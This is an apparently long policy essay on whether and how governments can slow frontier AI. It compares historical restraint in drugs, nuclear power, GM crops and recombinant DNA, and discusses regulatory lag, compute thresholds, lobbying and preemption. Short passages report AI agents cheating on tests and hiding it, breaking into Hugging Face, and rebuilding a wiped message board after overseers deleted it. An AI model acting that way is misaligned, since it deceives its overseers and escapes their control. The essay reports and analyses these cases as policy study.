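Doubters can also cite old warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. After the 2023 call for a pause, developers built models much stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. Anthropic issued its June 2026 warning two months after declining to release its model Mythos to the public, and some researchers saw a pattern of alarming announcements that served the company's business.

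The higher the probability of disaster in a warning, the more a quiet period should count against it. Suppose a legislator thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 10% chance of catastrophe each year or no chance at all. After three years without a catastrophe, the legislator's confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 42%. If the figure had been 90%, that confidence should fall to about 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress, so that expert would expect 2026 to pass without one.

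Warnings about how models would behave have also proved more accurate than warnings that a particular model was too dangerous. Safety researchers had long said that AI agents might deceive the people testing them and act outside their instructions. Painter told the Senate that OpenAI's agents cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, called such incidents "our warning shots". Sceptics can no longer call this behaviour hypothetical, though they can still doubt that it leads to catastrophe.

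People who warn of danger can protect their credibility by giving odds and dates, and by acting on their warnings. In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the executives calling for a slowdown had named a model that would be delayed. Anthropic did so in November, when it postponed its next training run.

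## What happened when distrust and regulation slowed other technologies?

According to Grace, societies often forgo technologies that would have made money, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and several kinds of medical research. In one of her examples, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. But she chose her examples because restraint had occurred, so they show only that restraint is possible. Four well-documented cases help explain when restraint lasts and who continues despite it.

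### New drugs in the United States

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA decided within a fixed time that the company had not shown it to be safe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under this law, but the scandal over the birth defects the drug caused in Europe helped pass a stricter one. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over tests on people.

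*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced 41.5 drugs a year with chemical formulas never sold before from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, and so blamed the law for the entire fall.

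That conclusion is too strong, because the prediction left out other causes. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas) used Britain as a comparison. British companies had the same scientific knowledge and had also been through the thalidomide scandal, but they did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects everything except regulation, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The paper's more careful estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3 times, which is more than a third of the total increase.

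Some drug launches and research moved abroad. The FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. American companies increasingly launched their drugs in Britain first, or only there, and did more research abroad in the 1970s. But Britain tightened its own rules instead of keeping them loose to compete for this business. It introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963 and demanded proof of effectiveness from 1971. British research productivity then fell by 58% between the late 1960s and early 1970s, compared with 26% in the United States.

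Moving abroad did not free companies from American rules, because they still needed the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and the FDA was reluctant to accept foreign trials. A country with a large market can therefore influence how companies elsewhere develop products they need to sell there.

Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. His estimate left out any gain in safety, which matters most in the comparison with AI. Delay can also do much more harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

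### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. The average construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that construction costs, excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. After the late 1970s, nobody in the United States began building another reactor for at least 30 years.

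Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that 40% of US nuclear reactor cancellations came before 1979. Many people blame the cancellations on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March of that year and the safety rules that followed. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from 7% a year to about 3%, which raised the time demand takes to double from ten years to more than 23, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. By the early 1980s their capacity exceeded peak demand by at least 30%, compared with their usual target of 15–20%. Interest rates also reached about 20%.

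Regulation raised the cost of nuclear plants, but mostly for reasons other than the Three Mile Island accident. According to Touran (2020), a nuclear engineer, changes to plants added about 28% to their capital cost. Regulation prompted by the accident accounted for 12% of that increase and other regulation for 50%. Utilities chose to make the remaining changes to improve their operations.

The blame can't be divided exactly, because delays cost more when interest rates are high. Suppose a utility spreads its construction spending evenly and borrows at 10% a year. Interest adds about 42% to the bill if the plant takes seven years and 87% if it takes twelve, so the extra five years add 45 percentage points. At an interest rate of 5%, they add only 17. The same regulatory delay would therefore have added much less to the bill in a decade of low interest rates.

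Experience in other countries suggests that costs did not have to rise so much. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a study of 349 reactors in seven countries by two of its own researchers and a colleague. In that study, the American increase was an outlier, and costs fell steadily in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the plants. The institute favours nuclear power, and Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argued that the study used data selectively and left out interest. Leaving out interest is a serious flaw when estimating the cost of delays, because longer construction adds interest.

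Distrust probably mattered as well as law. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics. Local opposition could explain this difference more easily than federal safety rules, which applied in every state.

But neither opponents nor courts could stop the nuclear industry while demand was strong. The Calvert Cliffs court ruling on reactor licensing led to a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions, which ended in May 1972 (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*). The record 41 reactor orders came the following year. Regulation and protest had their greatest effect when the industry was already losing customers, so nuclear power is weaker evidence that they can restrain a technology than it first appears. AI companies were still gaining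 customers and increasing their spending in 2026.

Slowing nuclear power also harmed people. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* finds that the 1986 disaster slowed the growth of nuclear power worldwide, mainly through construction delays in democracies. Countries kept older, less safe reactors running longer, and additional nuclear plants would have displaced coal and reduced air pollution. Reason's *Nuclear Power Saves Lives* (2025) reports an estimate that nearly 400 more plants would otherwise have been built, and that the extra pollution killed far more people than the meltdown itself. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* argues that the accident was only one of several causes of the slowdown.

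Poberejsky and Gex (2024) calculate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million early deaths in the United States alone. They attribute the industry's stagnation to Three Mile Island, but orders had collapsed before the accident, and utilities had so much spare capacity that they were unlikely to have built all the plants needed. Even a tenth of the estimate would still be 230,000 deaths. Whether delaying a dangerous technology reduces harm therefore depends partly on what is used in its place.

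### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union (EU) allows its farmers to grow only one genetically modified (GM) crop, a maize called MON810 that produces its own insecticide. Spanish farmers have planted such maize since 1998 and have about 95% of the EU's GM area, according to Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*. The EU's GM area was 102,000 hectares, or 1% of its maize, according to a US Department of Agriculture report quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA: ‘Fear mongering’ keeps EU scared of growing GMOs* (2021). Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025 (AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*), roughly 2,000 times the EU figure.

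Some of this gap would exist even without restrictions. A farmer whose maize rarely suffers from the insects that MON810 kills has little reason to pay for the seed. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, also notes that even worldwide, GM crops covered only 4.2% of farmland in 2024, and that these were almost entirely four species grown in a few countries.

Law and distrust are hard to separate here. Nineteen EU countries ban the approved maize in all or part of their territory. Where it is legal, farmers may still avoid it because activists might destroy the crop and buyers might not want it, according to the American report. The report blames "fear mongering" by campaigners, but it comes from the government of a country that exports GM grain. European politicians have resisted GM crops for more than 25 years. *GAIN Reports from December 11, 2025* (2025) describes Hungary's GM-free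 status as a government priority, even though the country's plant breeders support gene editing, a newer technique.

Europeans could give up growing GM crops partly because other countries kept growing them. European farmers feed their animals on imported GM grain, so the EU still gets much of the benefit. European countries also accept medicines made with the same techniques. Paul Berg, a biochemist who helped to invent them, calls this paradoxical in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004). But patients can see what a new drug is for, while shoppers gain little from insect-resistant maize. People who campaign against a data centre while using a chatbot make a similar distinction.

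### The pause on recombinant DNA

Berg also led the committee that announced a voluntary pause on some genetic experiments on 18 July 1974. Biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and some feared they might create new diseases. The committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would have joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host.

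Every scientist complied with the pause, according to both Berg and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It ended after just over seven months, at a conference of about 150 scientists in Asilomar, California. Only four or five people voted against the rules that replaced it, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The rules required secure laboratories for riskier experiments and encouraged the use of weakened microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, adopted them the next day, and other countries introduced similar ones. The rules were in force for nearly four years before they were substantially relaxed, so they delayed far more work than the pause did.

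The scientists who expected no danger turned out to be right. Berg wrote 30 years later that researchers had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The caution therefore had little benefit, but nobody could have known that in 1975. Scientists had agreed not to do some of the experiments that would have settled the question. AI researchers face the same difficulty.

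The pause succeeded even though biologists were competitive. James Watson, who had helped to call for it, demanded its end on the second day of the conference. But biologists competed mainly for credit, which they could get only by publishing their experiments. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to keep the discovery secret or admit to having broken it. By contrast, an AI company can profit from a secret experiment by using the result to build a better model.

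*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an experiment that alarmed scientists also encouraged entrepreneurs, although the steady flow of products did not begin until the mid-1980s. Berg doubts that a similar conference could settle later disputes, because they often involve economic self-interest and opponents have had time to harden their positions. At Asilomar the scientists acted early. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government control, which made them keener to agree on their own rules.

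Like Berg's committee, the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI were warning about their own work. But unlike the biologists, who stopped the work, they asked for tools to slow it down.

### How AI compares

The table sets frontier AI beside the four cases on the conditions most likely to affect whether restraint holds.

| | US nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | US drugs after 1962 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
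|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to hold back | Dozens of utilities | A few seed companies and many farmers | Scientists in many laboratories | Dozens of companies | A handful of companies |
| How visible the activity is | Very | Very, since crops grow in open fields | Little until publication | Little in the laboratory, very at sale | Data centres very, internal research hardly |
| Private prize for going first | Small | Moderate | Mostly scientific credit | Large, thanks to patents | Enormous |
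| Military value | Little for power stations | None | Possible but distant | Little | High |
| Speed of change | Years per plant | Years per variety | Months per experiment | About two years per drug before 1962, much longer later | Months per model |

AI is easier to regulate in one clear respect, because so few companies can build the strongest models. Watching five developers should be easier than watching every genetics laboratory in the world. But AI is harder to regulate than any of the four other technologies in two respects, its potential rewards and its military value. The American government kept building nuclear weapons while utilities were cancelling reactors, so public distrust of a technology does not necessarily restrain its military use.

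How much a regulator can see depends on which activity it wants to slow. The FDA could enforce its rules because an untested drug was worth little to a company that couldn't sell it. An unreleased AI model is immediately useful to its developer for research. The closest equivalent to the 1962 drug law would therefore control when a company sells a new model and also, as SB 27 would, how the company uses it in its own research. The speed of AI development makes this harder. The Senate hearings that led to the drug law began in 1959, three years before it passed, and a frontier developer might release a dozen models in that time.

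### Does competition defeat restraint?

Of the four cases, drug regulation gives the best evidence that governments can restrain a profitable industry. Companies had a strong reason to resist, and their business was not already in decline, yet the rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and Britain adopted similar ones. The case of GM crops shows how long restraint can last despite foreign competition. Both cases show that a country need not abandon its rules as soon as others go ahead.

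GM crops are also the best evidence for the opposite claim, that competition makes restraint ineffective. European bans did not stop farmers elsewhere from planting a record area of GM crops. Nuclear construction continued in France and South Korea after American orders stopped, and drug companies moved some of their launches and research abroad. In each case, governments controlled what happened in their own territory or market but had much less power elsewhere.

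A ban at home is enough for many Europeans who dislike GM crops, because it keeps the plants out of nearby fields. A national ban would not be enough for AI if a model built in one country could cause a catastrophe everywhere. Of the cases in this section, only the biologists of 1974 faced a similar problem, since a new disease could have crossed borders, and they did get researchers in every country to hold back. But they paused only certain experiments, for seven months, when almost nobody could make money by refusing.

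## Why do rules fall behind the companies they govern?

The biologists who announced a pause in July 1974 had working rules by the following February. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and AI developers now replace their best models every few months. AI companies also influence what the rules say and when they take effect, which helps them stay ahead.

### Too early to know, too late to change

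David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars call it a "pacing problem" when technology changes faster than legislators and courts can respond. The term is older than the proposals to pace AI and is unrelated to them.

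In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws in 2025. A few years earlier, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have required useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026, he thought governments knew enough to regulate AI models as they do aircraft. Outside experts would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block models that failed. He also feared that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

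Waiting until the danger is clear is reasonable, but legislators then need more time to put rules in place. The EU's AI Act took more than five years from proposal to enforcement.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | A leading model of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, which writes short passages of text |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on its contents | GPT-4 |
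| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5, which reasons before it answers |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public |

The original proposal dealt with uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and put no duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties after ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations. The Commission could not fine a developer until 32 months after the political agreement, and companies have until August 2027 to make models already on sale in August 2025 comply. The full-speed race in Gan's scenario takes 18 months, so it could have started and finished within those 32 months.

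Some of the delay was useful. Companies and officials needed time to write the code of practice, and a law finished in 2022 would not have covered general-purpose models. But a legislature that takes five years to pass a law will often regulate models that developers have already replaced.

The United States has been slower still. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. In those weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a stronger model.

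### How a compute threshold ages

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models as researchers find more efficient methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, takes about a month on 10,000 AI chips of the early 2020s. The table shows how many of these chips it would take to train an equally capable model in a month as methods improve.

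| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,300 chips | 1,100 chips | 370 chips |
| 10 times | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 10 chips |
| 60 times | 170 chips | 3 chips | Less than 1 chip |

The highest estimate is unlikely to hold for three years in a row. Even at the lowest estimate, after about four years a developer that stays just below a fixed threshold could build a model that would have needed 100 times that threshold when the law was written. At the highest estimate, this would take 13 or 14 months.

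Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which a threshold based only on training compute does not measure.

A fixed threshold also catches more developers far from the frontier over time, because chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them. When negotiators chose 10^25 operations in December 2023, only a couple of models clearly exceeded it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The rule therefore becomes too strict for ordinary models, even though it is increasingly too loose for the most dangerous ones.

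### Models that no customer has used

A rule that starts to apply when a company releases a model doesn't cover the time when only the company's own researchers use it. If the company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, that gap lasts four months. If the company shelves the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the rule never applies.

Companies themselves can be slow to notice what their internal models are doing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A regulator that waited for a product launch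 would have learned of this even later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. If building time fell from six months to two while checking still took three, the developer would be building models faster than it could check them. The comparison is simple enough for the public to follow. But a developer could improve its figures by checking less thoroughly, so an outsider would have to judge the checks as well.

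Amodei's November outline would close part of the gap. According to Parekh, it would require companies to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, because they can lose control of an internal model, or have it stolen, just as easily as a released one.

### How governments could lose the option

A late rule can still work if the government can undo what happened in the meantime. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks when a government could not do so. His paper starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. The plan works only while a dangerous model needs a large, visible cluster of chips.

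The paper lists 15 developments that could defeat such a plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training; new kinds of AI; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running |
| Difficult | Too many untracked chips; more places that make chips; training spread over small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; shifts in world power |
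| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' influence; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Building a dangerous model is hard to reverse because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, but a handful can run the finished model. The weights of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on many chips. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone, so governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

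Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to distinguish AI training from other uses of chips, collect information about companies' capabilities and start talking to China. These steps are meant to let governments impose a halt later, with a fairly small burden today, though he doesn't ask for a halt now.

His distinction between reversible and irreversible developments is useful because it identifies the delays that matter most. But his ratings are judgments, and he accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are. That uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it leaves governments unable to tell how early they need to act. His recommendations also do little about more efficient training or the building of dangerous models, two of the developments he considers almost impossible to reverse, so a government could follow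 all of his advice and still lose the chance to intervene while monitoring developments.

### Faster rules and who might misuse them

A legislature can keep up better by setting the aim of a law and letting an agency adjust the details. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold of 10^25 training operations without a new law, while California's SB 53 only has a state department recommend changes to legislators once a year. An agency would still have to act quickly. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, it must cut a compute threshold by about 9% every month to keep covering equally capable models, or by about 29% if they become sixty times as efficient.

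Officials who can change a rule quickly can also use that power to punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four dangers he names, and he wants protection against political favouritism. Such protection takes time, and if the government had to spend three months in court before it could stop a model, the developer might have finished another one by then. A law could let an agency stop a model at once for 30 days and require it to convince a judge before extending the order. This would limit the damage from a bad order without leaving a dangerous model running during the trial.

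An expiry date would limit a different kind of error, because a useless or harmful rule would lapse unless legislators renewed it. But opponents could then end any rule by preventing a vote on renewal. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, because Congress did not renew it. Yet Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers from 2001 that also had expiry dates. The outcome depends on who has influence at the deadline, and AI companies are likely to have more of it each year. Expiry dates are better suited to preemption laws than to safety rules, because a law that stops states from acting becomes more harmful as it ages.

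Embedded evaluators would help officials learn about new dangers sooner. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, but if the industry pays them the same salary, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

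Barnett suggests a better model, nuclear inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but it employs the inspectors itself and moves them to another plant after at most seven years. The same arrangement for AI would answer most of Karpf's objection, though a government would still struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

### Money, elections and preemption

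AI companies and investors have spent heavily to influence these choices. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million that year from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By February 2026, Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that month, when Meta and Leading the Future together had more than nine times as much.

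Amodei described Anthropic's own campaign in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) summarises. The company funded opposition to Leading the Future. It also pressed Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts to pass laws stronger than SB 53, and Amodei believes it played a key part in passing the strongest state law, in Illinois.

Opponents of regulation have not reliably won elections by spending money, as the 2026 governors' races showed. Spending probably helps them more in negotiations over details that few voters follow. There, a company can benefit from delaying a law without defeating it. If it finishes a new model every three months, a nine-month delay lets it build three more before the law applies.

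Much of the industry has made preempting state AI laws its main federal aim. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, supporters tried to attach one to the annual defence bill and failed again. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Parekh reports that both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating.

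When Congress overrides state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that such federal laws usually pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. If so, each new state law makes AI companies more willing to accept a federal one. States that act early may therefore influence national policy even if Congress later overrides them.

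Preemption, in which a federal law replaces state laws, is risky if the federal law is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework covered preemption in far more detail than thresholds, measurement methods or the organisations that would assess models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. Preemption can also make the pacing problem worse, because 50 states have many chances to correct a mistake, while Congress may not return to the subject for years.

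### SB 1047 and the bill that leaked

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to put binding safety duties on frontier developers. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

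凤凰网 reports that Amodei expected the bill to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for it, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. Anthropic wanted to limit the state's power to sue before harm had happened. Legislators accepted several of its changes, which weakened the bill, but it still failed. A year later California passed the much milder SB 53.

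Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

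Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found other problems with the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to its views or those of the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The bill would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without giving the department power to set new standards, so only Congress could have updated the rules.

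Anthropic's draft bill did have better provisions than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on company security, escaped models and automated research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was not precise enough, and that the company promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators treat a company's draft as what it is asking for, so a weak draft moves negotiations toward a weaker law even if the company would welcome a stronger one.

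Amodei answered at length on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its task, and he had not read it. 凤凰网 adds that he accepted responsibility for two mistakes: making the text look like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He said he hadn't read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law.

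This fits badly with what Anthropic said in October, when a spokesperson described the contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as Bot Mutiny reports. Still, Amodei's November outline is much stronger than the leaked draft. The criticism may have helped to change the company's position, although Amodei had already moved in that direction in his September essay.

### Contracts that assume speed

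AI companies have also made commitments to their suppliers that would be hard to meet if they slowed down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That would be about $52 billion a year if spread over ten years.

Suppose a developer has annual sales of $50 billion, expects them to double next year, and agrees to pay $80 billion for compute that year. If sales reach $100 billion, it can pay. If a slower release schedule sets growth back by six months, sales reach only about $71 billion and the company is $9 billion short. It then has to borrow, find new investors or rush to release its next model. Its suppliers have built data centres expecting the same growth, so they also want the company to grow quickly.

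Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks despite its contracts, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that this capital will prevent companies from slowing down. But the contracts affect which rules a company can accept. According to Parekh, in September Amodei suggested two ways to pace AI: limit the compute that companies use for capability research, or block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He now prefers to block models, because that rewards companies for making them safer. It also avoids leaving a company with expensive chips that it is not allowed to use for research. Both reasons favour the same rule, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each one influenced his preference.

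### Would the rules shut out rivals?

In October 2025, the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*), and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

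Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued testing and auditing have fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and start-ups can't. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of sales at a company with annual sales of $50 billion, and half at one with sales of $20 million.

The argument is sound for a rule that covers every company, but the laws Anthropic has supported exempt some. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and help their challengers, and that SB 53 exempts any company with sales below $500 million. Under that exemption, the small company in the example would pay nothing.

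| Rule | Who bears most of the cost | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's reports | Developers with sales above $500 million | Start-ups |
| SB 27's cap and waiting period | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Smaller rivals |
| EU duties above 10^25 operations | Every developer above the threshold, whatever its income | The largest developers |
| Compulsory tests for every model | Small developers, relative to their income | The largest developers |
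| Fewer direct chip sales to small buyers, as Barnett suggests | Companies that want their own chips | Cloud providers |

Companies just above a threshold have the most reason to complain. A challenger with sales of $600 million would spend 1.7% of its sales on the same compliance, and such companies are among the most likely to threaten the leaders. Limiting the pace of development could also keep a leader ahead, since customers have less reason to switch if nobody can offer a better model. Amodei says he wants to slow only the very best models and let the others catch up, which would have the opposite effect. Legislators can check whether a bill does that without guessing his motives.

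Exempting small companies carries a risk that grows as thresholds age. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and change. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, an exempt company will eventually be able to build one. A rule that is fair to newcomers therefore needs regular revision to remain safe.

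*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Liability has an advantage here because it needs no threshold or updates, but it has the weaknesses against catastrophe described earlier. Investors in AI companies that would escape regulation have a financial interest in light rules, just as Anthropic may have one in strict rules.

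### Who should set the pace?

Karpf also distrusts Amodei's proposals, but he wants more government. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that a company that wants to win will support only regulation that suits it. He notes that Amodei asks the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks an industry should not be allowed to design its own supervision, even if its leaders mean well.

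Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that the agency could enforce the law much more aggressively against AI companies. This would avoid some of the delay, since officials can use existing powers without waiting for Congress. But those powers are mainly meant for dealing with deception and unfair competition, and they would be an awkward way to limit research inside a company.

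Amodei's November outline answers part of Karpf's objection because it would let a public agency decide whether to block a model, but it doesn't change who drafts the rules. A legislator could accept what the companies say about the danger and still ask independent experts to write the bill. Those experts would need to understand frontier models and be willing to work for a government salary.

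## Does slowing one country hand the lead to another?

A US law that slowed every American developer would leave Chinese ones free to carry on. Politicians of both parties have used competition with China to argue for speed. Lawfare quotes the Republican Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China, and the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

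People who fear a catastrophe can make this objection too. Suppose American developers would run a 30% risk of catastrophe at full speed and 15% if they slowed down, while a Chinese developer would run a 40% risk. A slowdown that let the Chinese developer build superintelligence first would raise the risk from 30% to 40%. The United States would also have weaker AI for defence and less to bargain with. If the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting control, the United States could never regain the lead. The same reasoning applies to a careful company that slows down while a careless one in the same country doesn't, though a national law could bind both.

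Nobody has shown that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. But even if China is equally careful, the United States could bear the drawbacks of a delay and get few of its benefits. How long the United States can delay without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead and on how fast China would advance without an American frontrunner to follow.

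### How far ahead is the United States?

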